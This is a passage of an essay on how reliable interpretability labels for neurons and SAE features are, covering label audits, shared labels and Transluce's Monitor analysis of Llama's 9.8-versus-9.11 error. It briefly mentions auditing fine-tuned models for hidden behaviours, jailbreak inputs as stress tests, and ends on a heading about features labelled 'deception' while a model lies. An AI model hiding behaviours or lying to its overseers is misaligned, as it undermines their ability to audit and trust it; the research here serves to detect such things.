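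A neuron's offshoots can make its label misleading. Cammarata thinks neurons grow them during training. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In the audit's terms, it may well have one main job, but "Titanic" is still the wrong conclusion when it fires on a passage about steam engines, just as "cars" would be wrong when the V-shape neuron fires on a picture of a cat. The 90% figure is evidence that neurons are orderly, but not that a short label covers what they do.

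Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the token "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two unrelated uses if judged by its inputs, but only one if judged by its output. Its automated label, from Transluce's set, describes when it activates and doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap, whose work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, also report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata only on a narrow point, because a neuron that means different things on different prompts would still be consistent with the finding.

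### Goodfire's test on Qwen3.6

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical study of a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, followed the essay in November. The model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to only a few groups of neurons.

The team first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. They concluded that most of a neuron's influence comes from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and focused on those.

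To count uses, they traced which earlier neurons drove each strong activation and which later neurons used it, then grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that was overwhelmingly responsible for the neuron's effects, though the team says some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Grouping by connections avoids some of the guesswork in judging whether two texts share a topic, and it ties "one use" to what the model does.

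Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. In a third test, the team switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with the judge's token-by-token guesses. In the strong activation range, the guesses undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.

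These results are much better than OpenAI's in 2023. But random text makes the first test easy, for the same reason that detection scores were lenient. A judge can reject nearly all random text whether a neuron's label is "Colorado" or "the western United States". Passages about Utah or Wyoming would distinguish the two labels.

The test is also a weak check for a second use. Suppose half the passages make the neuron fire, the judge misses a share m of those, and it wrongly accepts a share e of the silent ones. Then

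accuracy = 1 − (m + e)/2

If the judge makes no errors on random text (e = 0), a label could omit the uses behind 10% of the firing passages (m = 10%) and still reach 95% accuracy. Omitting a use behind 1% of them would lower accuracy by half a percentage point.

The other results have a similar limit. Finding text that makes a neuron fire very strongly confirms the use in the label but doesn't test for other uses. The 2.9% rise in loss is an average over many tokens, and if all of it fell on one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens would be nearly four times the usual level. The rise may well be spread more evenly, but someone investigating a failure is by definition looking at tokens where the model did unusually badly.

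### Objections to the Goodfire results

Some of the criticism is general. In the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and thought the essay misleads the public about the state of the field.

testingthewaters (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, raised a more specific objection in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. They liked the work but argued that everything depends on which texts Goodfire tested, since people want interpretability for situations nobody anticipated. They suggested trying gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), "glitch tokens" that make models behave oddly, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. The BERT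 neurons whose apparent meaning changed with the text collection are a reason to take this objection seriously. A neuron with one dominant mode on web pages might have another on jailbreaks.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, asking how many neurons each must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The post also points out that Goodfire's test left alone a "shared expert", a group of neurons that is always on. Counting it, Goodfire's model kept about 18% of its active neurons and not 7.8%.

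None of this tests whether neurons have one main use, and inneratom-ai has promised a separate labelling study of the 90% claim. The raw numbers still matter to people who read labels, because if 286,000 neurons contribute to one token and 1% of them are firing for a reason their labels omit, that token comes with nearly 2,900 misleading labels. A diagnostic tool will show only a few of the 286,000 neurons, so how many misleading labels a reader sees depends heavily on how the tool chooses them.

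### A rare use behind a rare failure

In an appendix, Tigges and colleagues discuss a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode, which is the kind of neuron that "one dominant use" is meant to cover. The following numbers are invented. Suppose the neuron fires on 10,000 passages, 9,900 about Colorado and 100 about tornadoes elsewhere, and its label is "Colorado". Label recall is 0.99, which is better than almost any label in the earlier audits. Now suppose the model rarely goes wrong on the Colorado passages but often does on the others:

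| Use | Firings | Failures per firing | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 |
| Tornadoes | 100 | 1 in 50 | 2.00 |

Two-thirds of the failures on which this neuron fires would then involve the use that the label omits. In general, if the rare use makes up a share q of firings, and the rare and dominant uses come with failure rates r and d, the rare use's share of the failures is

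qr / (qr + (1 − q)d)

When r and d are equal, this equals q, and an investigator can safely rely on the dominant use. When failures are 200 times as frequent with the rare use, as here, it is 67% even though q is 1%. Real ratios could be far smaller, and Goodfire's headline figures don't measure them. But models tend to do worse on unusual inputs, so assuming that the two rates are equal would be rash.

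A related second use may also be harder for the reader to notice. If a neuron labelled "Colorado" fired on a Korean recipe, most people would suspect the label. If it fired on a botched storm warning for Kansas, they could easily explain it, because Colorado has tornadoes too and the model might have placed the storm in the wrong state. A reader who stops there has been misinformed by an incomplete label. But if they then see the neuron fire on tornado reports from Florida and Italy and still insist that the model was representing Colorado, they are anchored on the label. If Cammarata is right that most extra uses are related offshoots, labels will be correct more often than the older picture implied, and their mistakes will be easier to explain away.

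Looking at more of the neuron's activations is a slow way to find the second use, because a random 20 firings would include a tornado passage only 18% of the time. Gurnee and colleagues recommend searching text where the labelled concept should be absent. To check a neuron that seems to detect French, they would look at its strongest activations in collections with little French text. For the storm warning, that means running the model on weather reports from Kansas. Nearly every firing there would belong to the tornado use, so a handful of reports would probably be enough to reveal it.

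An investigator studying a fine-tuned model (one trained further for a particular purpose) can also start from what the extra training changed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the original, and reported that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Such a comparison can draw attention to a neuron that the auditor would have had no reason to examine from its label. The auditor still has to work out what the neuron is doing, and a label that names only its dominant use could mislead them.

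## One label on 101 features

One label can end up on many features that behave differently. McCann counted shared labels in a set of 722 SAE features that researchers had labelled by hand, taken from Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia 70M. The set has only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of the features share theirs with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", is on 101 features, followed by "plural animate nouns" on 36 and "promotes singular verbs" on 25.

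The average label covers 3.07 features, but most features have one of the popular labels. The label of a randomly chosen feature covers, on average, more than 20 of the 722 features.

### How far a label narrows the search

McCann also calculated, in bits, how much a reader learns from a label about which feature it belongs to. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so picking out one feature from 722 takes log₂ 722 = 9.50 bits.

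Suppose a reader learns the label, and n features share it. The reader still needs log₂ n bits to find the right one:

- For a label on one feature, nothing remains.
- For "she", which is on 10 features, 3.32 bits remain.
- For "plural nouns", 6.66 bits remain, so the label has supplied only 2.84 of the 9.50.

Averaging over all the features gives

remaining bits = Σ (n/722) × log₂ n = 2.85

where the sum runs over the 235 labels. The average label therefore supplies 9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits, or 70% of what the reader needs. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among 2^2.85 ≈ 7 equally likely candidates.

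Among the features, 129 have a label to themselves and 101 share the label "plural nouns", so a typical label does not leave exactly seven candidates. A reader who guessed at random among the features with the right label would be correct 235 times in 722, or about a third of the time.

Both figures cover only the labelled features. These come from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B that contain more than a million features, and "plural nouns" would presumably fit others too.

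### What the short labels left out

The researchers could add a note to each label, and some of their notes on "plural nouns" features show how the features differ. One feature is active in "algebra contexts" and another in "scientific and coding contexts". Others respond in "multiple languages", or predict particular words such as "are" and "were". The researchers wrote that one feature is active mainly in prepositional phrases, but added "not sure if spurious". Only 70 of the 722 features have a note, and 39 of those notes contain a hedge like "mostly" or "except". A dashboard that showed only the labels would omit these notes.

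Readers can mistake the label for the name of one particular mechanism. Suppose a paper reports that Gemma uses a "plural nouns" feature to choose between "is" and "are". An investigator has a prompt on which the model chose the wrong verb. She searches for that label and steers a feature she finds, but the verb doesn't change. If that feature responds only in algebra, the experiment hasn't tested the paper's claim. McCann suggests reading such claims as claims about one of the features with that label. It would be even safer for papers to give the model, layer and feature number, which identify a feature exactly.

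*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, describes its labels as aids for reading the tables, not as "definitive names for model circuits".

McCann argues that shared labels are a separate problem from inaccurate ones, because a label can be true of every feature that has it. But if a label claims that its feature fires on every text that fits the label, and on no others, two features that fire on different texts can't both deserve it. "Plural nouns" has poor label precision for a feature that responds to them only in algebra. Shared labels are a separate problem only when the features fire on the same texts but sit in different layers or affect the output differently.

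### Scoring a label against similar features

A detection score can't show that features share a label, because it measures only how well a label predicts one feature's firings. McCann proves a simple version of this, in which two features that have the same label and fire on the same test texts must get the same score.

The score can also be high when the features fire on different texts. Suppose feature A fires on bee stings and feature B on honey-making, and both are labeled "bees". Random excerpts where the features are silent rarely mention bees, so both features would score almost perfectly. The label "plural nouns" is an exception because plural nouns appear in nearly every paragraph, so random excerpts would quickly show that the label is too broad for a feature that fires only in algebra.

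McCann proposes a discrimination score, which tests whether the label separates a feature from its neighbours. It has three steps:

1. Find the k features whose firings overlap most with the feature's own. The overlap is the number of texts on which both fire, divided by the number on which at least one does.
2. For each neighbour, collect pairs of texts. The feature fires on the first text and the neighbour doesn't, and the other way round for the second.
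3. Show a judge the label and ask how likely each text is to make the feature fire. The score is the share of pairs in which the first text gets the higher probability, averaged over the neighbours.

Another feature, C, might fire on wasp stings. One pair of texts for A and B might be "A bee stung her hand" and "The bees made little honey this year". The label "bees" fits both, so the judge can only guess. For A and C, the second text might be "A wasp stung her hand", which doesn't fit the label, so the judge can rule it out.

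| Label for feature A | Against B (honey-making) | Against C (wasp stings) | Discrimination score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bees" | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| "insect stings" | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| "bee stings" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The table counts a tie as half a success. McCann's formula gives ties no credit, so a judge that assigned both texts the same probability would score 0 instead of the intended 0.5.

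The method also needs texts on which each feature fires without the other. If a fourth feature fired on everything about bees, including stings, no text would make A fire without it, and the score couldn't compare the two. It also couldn't compare features that always fire together, which are the ones the proof is about.

With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the judge rates 64 texts per feature. McCann estimates that this takes about 32 times as much compute as a detection score, but he seems to count a detection score as a single question, whereas Paulo and colleagues used 200 excerpts per feature. Finding the neighbours may take more compute than rating the texts. McCann has not tried the score on real features, although the harder negatives in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* follow a similar idea.

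People can take a similar test. In the human evaluation for *SAEExplainer*, three annotators read a label and chose which of two texts with similar meanings activated the feature. They averaged 43.67 correct out of 50 with labels from the paper's own method, which did best, compared with 25 for guessing. If the second text were one that activates a neighbouring feature, the test would measure how well readers can use the label to tell the two features apart.

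McCann's alternative, which takes less work, is to divide the detection score by the number of features that share the label. The score for a "plural nouns" label would drop from 0.95 to 0.009. This penalises accurate labels on features that do the same thing, and the result depends on how many features have been labelled. The penalty is also easy to avoid by rewording the label.

### Why these features share so many labels

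The 722 features are not a typical sample. They come from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025), in which Marks, Rager and colleagues looked for the features that most influence particular behaviours. Most of that work was on grammar, such as how a model continues "The girls that the teacher sees" with "have" rather than "has". Features that affect this choice naturally have a lot to do with singulars and plurals. The team also wanted to sort features by role, such as detecting whether a noun is plural or promoting a verb form, and giving many features the same label is useful for that.

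The set also pools two models and many layers. Each SAE covers one place in one model, so a concept that the model represents in ten layers could easily produce ten features with the same label. Of the 106 labels that appear more than once, 60 span at least two layers. McCann acknowledges that some of this repetition may reflect redundancy in the model rather than a fault in the labels.

Pooling doesn't explain all of it, though. The 101 "plural nouns" features occupy 18 sites (a site is one component of one layer), an average of between five and six per site. All ten "she" features are at a single site, as are all nine "he" features.

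Even there, a shared label may do no harm, though it becomes a problem when someone needs to single out one feature. In another experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. They inspected the 67 features in Pythia that influenced the classifier, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and switched those off. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's accuracy at identifying profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while its agreement with the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Many of the features responded to gendered pronouns or names, and nobody needed to tell the "she" features apart because they all had to be switched off.

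### Machine labels repeat topics more than words

McCann expects machine-written labels to be at least as repetitive, and probably more so, but did not measure this. McCann argues that pipelines use fewer activations than the researchers did and choose labels by detection score, which doesn't penalise giving several features the same label. The first reason is shaky because, for the classifier at least, Marks and colleagues read top-activating examples and promoted tokens on Neuronpedia, much the same evidence that a labelling model gets.

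Labels more likely repeat because they tend to name the general category than because they are too short. McCann also argues that labels averaging three words can't distinguish millions of features, but a vocabulary of 1,000 words gives a billion three-word sequences. If only one in a thousand made sense, that would still be a million labels.

Machine labels may well repeat less by McCann's measure, which counts only identical wording. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, had two common methods label the same GPT-2 features five times, using different samples of each feature's examples. The wording matched 12.2% of the time with one method and never with the other. If a model rarely gives one feature the same label twice, it will rarely give two features the same label, even when they respond to the same thing. Neuronpedia has features labelled "references to plural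 forms of nouns", "the plural form of nouns" and "variations and plural forms of nouns". McCann's method would count three distinct labels, but a reader could hardly use them to tell the features apart.

### Five coffee features in one layer

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested whether differences in wording like these mean anything. They used public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, with labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini, to try to replicate Anthropic's work on features. Across the model's 32 layers, they found more than 150 features whose labels mention coffee, including five in layer 18.

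For each of the five, the team chose ten terms that suited its label better than the others. "Coffeehouse playlist" was for the feature about cafés, for example, and "Pinot Noir" for the one about wine and coffee. If the labels distinguished the features, each feature should have responded most strongly to its own terms. The figures below are summed activations, rescaled so that the features can be compared:

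| Terms chosen to fit | That label's own feature | Strongest of the five features |
|---|---|---|
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | 0.48 | 3.38 |
| "mentions of coffee and related terms" | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| "references to coffee and coffee-related experiences" | 0.86 | 1.81 |
| "references to cafés and coffee culture" | 4.18 | 4.18 |
| "references to coffee and its cultural significance" | 1.09 | 4.16 |

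The right feature ranked first for two of the five sets, whereas random labels would average one. Ronge and colleagues conclude that the labels don't distinguish the features. That is slightly too strong, since the café feature clearly responded more to café terms, but it holds for most of the others.

The test was small and used terms without surrounding text, which put the wine-and-coffee feature at a disadvantage. In a separate check, the feature did not fire on "coffee" alone but did fire after phrases like "cup of" and "drank", including in "cup of poison". So the feature is easy to distinguish from its neighbours, but not by the topic in its label.

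Three of the 150 or so features, in layers 6, 19 and 29, shared the label "references to coffee" but responded differently to the same passage about coffee. The one in layer 29 fires on the letters "coff", so it also responds to "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues steered it strongly downwards on a sentence about a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". Anyone who assumed the three features were interchangeable would have had no reason to expect this.

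Larger SAEs probably contain more of these clusters. Ronge and colleagues cite an Anthropic example in which one "San Francisco" feature in an SAE with 1 million features became two in an SAE with 4 million and eleven in one with 34 million.

More detailed labels would help to separate such features, but only if the details are right. Boggust and colleagues gave 24 AI experts labels for 12 features and asked them to write phrases that would activate each feature and a near miss that wouldn't. One feature fired on variants of "expected to", and its label included the detail that the phrase indicates anticipation about future events. A participant relied on this and wrote, as a near miss, a sentence about someone not knowing what "expected to" means. The feature fired strongly on it. A shorter label in a pattern notation, which gave only the words, avoided the problem. But for two of the 12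 features the longer labels worked much better, in one case because "days of the week indicating specific events" prompted people to write longer phrases, which activated the feature more strongly than "Monday" alone.

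## Explaining a wrong answer from labels: why Llama said 9.11 is bigger than 9.8

Someone who wants to know why a model gave a wrong answer can't read the label of every active neuron, so diagnostic tools group and summarise the labels first. Monitor, which Transluce released in October 2024, does this for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One of its first uses was to investigate a mistake that many language models made at the time. When asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 was bigger, Llama often chose 9.11.

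Meng, Huang and colleagues (2024) used their tool, *Monitor*, to find neurons whose labels were about Bible verses. When they silenced those neurons, Llama's accuracy on similar questions rose from 55% to 76%. This is good evidence that the neurons contributed to the mistake, but much weaker evidence for the explanation the labels suggest, that Llama had treated the numbers as Bible verses.

### Activation and attribution

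Monitor can rank neurons by activation or by attribution. The activation ranking shows which neurons are firing unusually strongly compared with their own normal range. Attribution is an estimate of how much a neuron contributed to a particular token of the answer, such as the "11" in "9.11". A common way to calculate it is

attribution = activation × (change in the token's score per unit of activation)

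Suppose one neuron has an activation of 4 and each unit of activation adds 0.1 to the token's score, while another has an activation of 1 and each unit adds 0.9. The first neuron is more active, but its attribution is only 0.4, compared with 0.9 for the second, so the second usually matters more when explaining an answer. Attribution is an estimate, because the effect of each unit may change as the activation falls towards zero. A more direct test is to silence the neuron and measure how the score changes.

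Both rankings produce lists of numbers, and the words come from labels that Transluce had written in advance. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labelled each of the model's 458,752 neurons twice, once for strongly positive activations and once for strongly negative ones. Each time, a version of GPT-4o mini read 10 to 20 top-activating examples and proposed 25 labels, and a second model kept the one that best predicted activations on 20 top-activating excerpts and five random ones. The labelling cost about $21,000. On 100 neurons, the machine's labels scored an average of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for labels by a human expert who could revise them to raise the score.

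The scoring relied mostly on top-activating excerpts, which matters a great deal for Monitor. The attribution ranking is the better guide to what influenced the answer, but Choi and colleagues warn in a footnote that neurons with high attribution can have activations below the range they used for labelling. The label might then not describe the kind of text that activates the neuron at that level.

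### From active neurons to "September 11 attacks"

A user who typed in the question about 9.8 and 9.11 did not see a list of activations and work out a pattern from it. Monitor pointed them to a few named groups of neurons, including "September 11 attacks", "gravitational dynamics" and one about Bible verses. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, describe how the tool forms its groups. The table adds the steps before and after:

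| Step | What decides the result |
|---|---|
| Rank the neurons active on the question | Activation or attribution |
| Look up each neuron's label | Other texts, on which the neuron fired most strongly |
| GPT-4o mini shortens the labels | The labels |
| Software groups labels with similar meanings | The labels |
| GPT-4o mini names each group | The labels |
| An "AI linter" points out groups that look out of place | The labels |
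| The user names a concept to silence, and the tool finds matching neurons | The labels |

Only the first step depends on what happened inside Llama when it processed the question. The later steps don't check whether the labels fit the neurons' behaviour on this prompt. Dasdan and colleagues also point out that the pipeline never tests a group's name against any neuron's activations, so the name only summarizes labels that are themselves summaries.

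Grouping by label can split neurons that behave alike. Suppose 60 neurons all fire on pairs of numbers separated by a full stop, but 20 have labels that mention Bible verses, 20 software versions and 20 dates. Monitor would probably show three separate groups, and the user could not easily see that all 60 were responding to the same thing.

The linter adds its own bias. It looks for concepts that seem irrelevant to the question, since these might be causing the mistake. A group called "September 11 attacks" therefore stands out, while one called "comparing decimals" would not look suspicious even if it caused the error.

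It is also easy to link the groups that Monitor did show to the numbers. The 11 September attacks are known as 9/11, the acceleration due to gravity is about 9.8 metres per second squared, and in the Bible, verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. Verse order would explain why Llama called 9.11 bigger, and so would date order, since 11 September comes after 8 September. Gravity has an equally obvious link to 9.8 but doesn't explain the mistake. An obvious link between a label and a number is therefore poor evidence that the label explains the error.

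Monitor can show a Bible group even when nobody has asked about the Bible. Dasdan and colleagues ran 54 moral questions through the tool. For a standard trolley problem, in which pulling a lever would save five people but kill one, one of the largest groups was on "comprehensive biblical references, divine themes" and had 82 neurons, while the first group about ethics had 77. A sports group was among the ten largest for 8 of the 17 questions in their first set, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a question about abortion policy.

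Religious language may be connected to a dilemma about death, but sport has little to do with abortion policy. Dasdan and colleagues suggest that a neuron labelled "sports" may respond to something more abstract, such as strategic competition. They didn't check individual labels on their prompts, so they can't say how many were wrong. Still, their results make a Bible group on a question about decimals less remarkable. Running a few hundred unrelated questions through Monitor would show how often a Bible group appears on them.

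### The silencing test

Besides reading the groups, Meng and colleagues ran an experiment, which is the main strength of their work. They tested Llama on 1,280 comparisons, then repeated the test with some neurons set to zero. To choose the neurons, they ranked all the labels by how closely they matched the phrase "bible verses" and took the top 500, about 0.1% of the total.

| Neurons silenced | Correct answers |
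|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| 500 with labels closest to "bible verses" | 76% |
| Random neurons | 54–57% |
| A combined set for several concepts | 77% or 79% |

The last row has two figures because the write-up gives accuracy as 0.79 in one place and 77% in another. By either figure, the combined set did only slightly better than the Bible neurons alone.

With 1,280 comparisons, chance would typically move a score by one or two percentage points, so a gain of 21 points, or about 270 more correct answers, is too large to be chance. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, describes the gain as a 21% reduction in the error rate, but errors fell from 45% to 24%, a reduction of nearly half. Just over half of the errors remained, so even if the Bible explanation is right, it doesn't account for most of the mistakes.

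The random neurons are a weak control. Most neurons are probably close to zero on any one token, so silencing 500 random ones changes little whatever they do. Neurons with labels about climbing are a more useful comparison, because they fired often on these questions but silencing them did not help. This shows that a group can be active on the question, and appear in Monitor, without contributing to the mistake, and that silencing just any active group would not have fixed it.

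One such group isn't enough to show that the Bible label is special. A stronger test would repeat the experiment with, say, 50 other phrases, choosing 500 neurons for each and matching the sets by how active they were. If the sets for "software versions", "legal clauses" and "times of day" also raised accuracy by about 20 points, there would be little reason to conclude that Llama had treated the numbers as verses.

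Choosing neurons by label also makes it unclear what the 500 have in common. The method returns 500 neurons whether or not that many have labels about Bible verses, so the lowest-ranked ones might have labels about sermons or numbered chapters instead. It leaves out any neuron that responds to verses but has a label about something else. "Bible neurons" therefore means neurons whose labels resemble a phrase, and the silencing test shows only that something in that set matters.

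### "These neurons matter" and "this concept caused the error"

None of the comparisons contained a Bible verse, so every time a Bible neuron fired on them, it was an off-label activation. The Bible explanation assumes that the neuron still represented Bible verses inside Llama in these cases. The neuron could instead have a second use that its label doesn't mention.

The result of silencing the neurons can't distinguish between these possibilities. Silencing them should raise accuracy whether they made Llama treat 9.11 as a verse or caused the mistake in some other way.

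Meng and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested alternatives. One is distraction, in which the neurons interfere with the comparison without changing how Llama interprets the numbers. Their irrelevant activity could obscure a weak signal about which number is larger. Another is that the neurons are polysemantic, so that the label describes one use and the mistake comes from another.

The second alternative has some independent support. Choi and colleagues, whose report came out on the same day as Monitor, say that experiments with the tool revealed "bible" neurons that fired on text with no biblical content, and suggest that superposition may be responsible. To judge the Bible explanation, a reader would need to know the label recall of these neurons, particularly on text with numbers in it.

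One plausible second use for such a neuron is detecting number format. The "religious texts" feature on Neuronpedia, which comes from the same Llama model, has a second label that gives "1:16" as an example of a verse marker. Like 9.11, this marker is two whole numbers separated by a punctuation mark. A neuron that responded to this form might well get a label about the Bible, because Bible references use it so often. But the neuron would contribute to the mistake by making Llama treat the "11" as a whole number, which has nothing to do with the Bible.

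These explanations make different predictions about other questions. The table shows roughly what should happen to Llama's answers when the neurons are silent:

| If the neurons… | "Which verse comes later, 9:8 or 9:11?" | "Which software version is newer, 9.8 or 9.11?" |
|---|---|---|
| represent Bible verses | Worse | No change |
| respond to number format | Worse | Worse |
| only distract | No change or better | No change or better |

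The predictions are rough because other neurons might compensate when these are inactive. But running both questions on a few hundred pairs of numbers would take little effort and reveal more about the concept than another 1,280 decimals would.

It would also help to report accuracy separately for pairs like 9.8 and 9.11, where the longer number is smaller, and pairs like 9.2 and 9.31, where it is larger. An intervention that only made Llama more likely to choose the shorter number as larger would raise accuracy on the first kind and lower it on the second. On a test made up mostly of the first kind, overall accuracy would rise even though Llama had become no better at comparing decimals.

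By December 2024, the summary of the work had become simpler. The abstract of Steinhardt's talk *Scalably Understanding AI with AI* lists "why language models often say that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11" among the puzzles that Monitor had helped to understand. An abstract has little room for alternative explanations, and this one doesn't mention the Bible, but a reader who has seen the group names will probably supply the Bible explanation themselves.

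### Testing whether the effect fits the label

In a later Transluce paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) read the same labels only after choosing neurons by attribution. They asked Llama questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires it to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin.

For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with high attribution and picked out 23 whose labels seemed particularly meaningful. The 23 fell into six groups, with names such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then steered each group, which changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, Llama named the capital of a different state.

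This is better evidence for a concept than a rise in accuracy is, because the change matches what we would expect from the label. Distraction could explain a better or worse answer, but not why suppressing "Texas" leads to another state's capital. The equivalent test for the Bible neurons would be to strengthen them and see whether Llama starts to discuss 9.8 and 9.11 as verses.

The method doesn't remove the influence of labels, since the team chose 23 neurons from 257 partly because their labels made sense. The other 234 also had high attribution, and some of them may have mattered just as much. The team also chose a steering strength for each group, which gave them several chances to find the expected effect. Arora and colleagues say the method still needs better labels, among other things.

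They also tested one neuron on all 50 questions. Its label was about the word "is" in sentences about state capitals, and they had already put it in the "say a capital" group because the label mentions capitals. Changing the neuron's activation was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions. Huang and colleagues never found a single neuron with that much influence in GPT-2 XL, although their tasks were different. The label describes only the text that activates the neuron, not this effect, but the steering test provided evidence for the name "say a capital".

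### Other explanations of the same mistake

Other researchers have explained errors like this one without mentioning the Bible. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews number errors, attributes them to how numbers are split into tokens. A model often receives 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9". If it compares the last tokens as whole numbers, it will judge 9.11 to be larger because 11 is greater than 9. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that models represent each digit of a number separately rather than the number's overall value, which they say sheds light on the errors models make with numbers. Sandoval applies this to 9.8 and 9.11.

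Both explanations concern how the model represents numbers, so they are compatible with one about Bible neurons. For example, if Llama receives "11" as a unit, that unit might influence the answer partly through neurons that respond to verse numbers.

A related experiment suggests that Llama may have information about the numbers' sizes but not use it. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) tested models on comparisons between different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct named the larger number correctly 55% of the time, while a simple classifier identified it from the model's internal state about 95% of the time. If the same is true of decimals, the mistake happens after Llama has computed the sizes, when it turns them into an answer. That would fit the distraction explanation quite well but not rule out the others. The task is different enough that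 the match with the earlier 55% is probably a coincidence.

Sandoval studied the same question in the same model and reached the most direct rival explanation, concluding that the prompt's format caused the mistake. Llama always answered wrongly when the prompt had "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it, and always answered correctly when the question was followed by "Answer:" instead. Sandoval then copied the output of the attention part of layer 10, which moves information between tokens, from the successful prompt to the failing one. This corrected the answer every time, and copying in the opposite direction produced the mistake.

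If that result is right, it is a problem for any explanation based only on the numbers, because the tokens for 9.8 and 9.11 are the same in both prompts and resemble the same verses. Something about the format would have to determine whether the tokens or the Bible neurons lead to a mistake.

But the paper has serious weaknesses. In the main text, the "Q:" and "A:" format is the one that fails, yet an appendix gives it as an example of a prompt that works. Sandoval reports 1,000 trials for the main results, but set the model to always choose the most likely token, so repeating one prompt 1,000 times adds almost no information beyond the first run.

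Sandoval also tested only five pairs of numbers. Llama made the mistake on two of them (9.8 and 9.11, and 10.9 and 10.11), and the repair worked only on the first. Sandoval nevertheless claims that the repair succeeds whenever the mistake occurs. Sandoval also claims that the repair needs eight even-numbered attention heads (the separate units that make up a layer's attention part), that any eight will do, and that odd-numbered heads never work. This would be surprising, because a head's number is little more than its position in a list.

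For another pair, Llama correctly said in both formats that 8.7 is bigger than 8.12. Both the Bible explanation and the token explanation would predict a mistake, because verse 12 comes after verse 7 and 12 is a bigger whole number than 7. A single pair can't refute either explanation, especially since Llama got 45% of Transluce's comparisons wrong, but it shows why it helps to check an explanation on examples other than the one that inspired it.

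Sandoval also used Monitor's code to find neurons that fired on "9.11", and most of them had similar activations in the two formats. The most active one was at 1.68 when Llama was right and 1.80 when it was wrong. Sandoval steered eight neurons chosen because they were more active in the failing format, but this did not fix the mistake. That doesn't contradict Transluce's result, since eight neurons are far fewer than 500 and Sandoval chose them in a different way.

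This explanation also uses labels. The paper lists 20 SAE features with names such as "Magnitude comparator", "Length confusion" and "Error blocker". These names describe roles in Sandoval's account of the mistake, which will make the account more convincing to readers. But Sandoval says the names are based on activation patterns and that future work should test what the features do. Nobody has switched off the "Error blocker" to see how the errors change, so its role is no better established than that of a Bible neuron, which Transluce did test by switching its neurons off.

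### Rupees in "berry"

Other people soon used Monitor in the same way. When Transluce announced its tools on LessWrong, one user commented that they had asked Llama "How many rs are in berry?" and it had answered zero. Monitor showed groups of neurons about currency and Indian cities. The user concluded that Llama was taking "rs" to mean rupees (often abbreviated "Rs") and suppressed those neurons. Llama then correctly answered two.

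The explanation is plausible, perhaps more so than the one about Bible verses, because "rs" is ambiguous. But it was tested on only one question, with no comparison with other neurons. Suppressing a group of active neurons could easily change a wrong answer to a different small number, and since the correct answer was two, the new number would be right by luck a fair share of the time. The user also wrote that the problem had "a similar shape" to the one with 9.8 and 9.11. Seeing an odd group of neurons explain that mistake may have made them more willing to accept a similar explanation for this one.

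We can't tell from the comment whether the label was wrong or whether it anchored the user. The user could have tested the label by asking how many times the letter R appears in "berry". That wording has no "rs", so if rupees were the cause, Llama should have answered correctly even with no neurons suppressed. If it still said zero, the user would have needed another explanation, and continuing to blame rupees would have been anchoring.

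## Features labelled "deception" while a model lies

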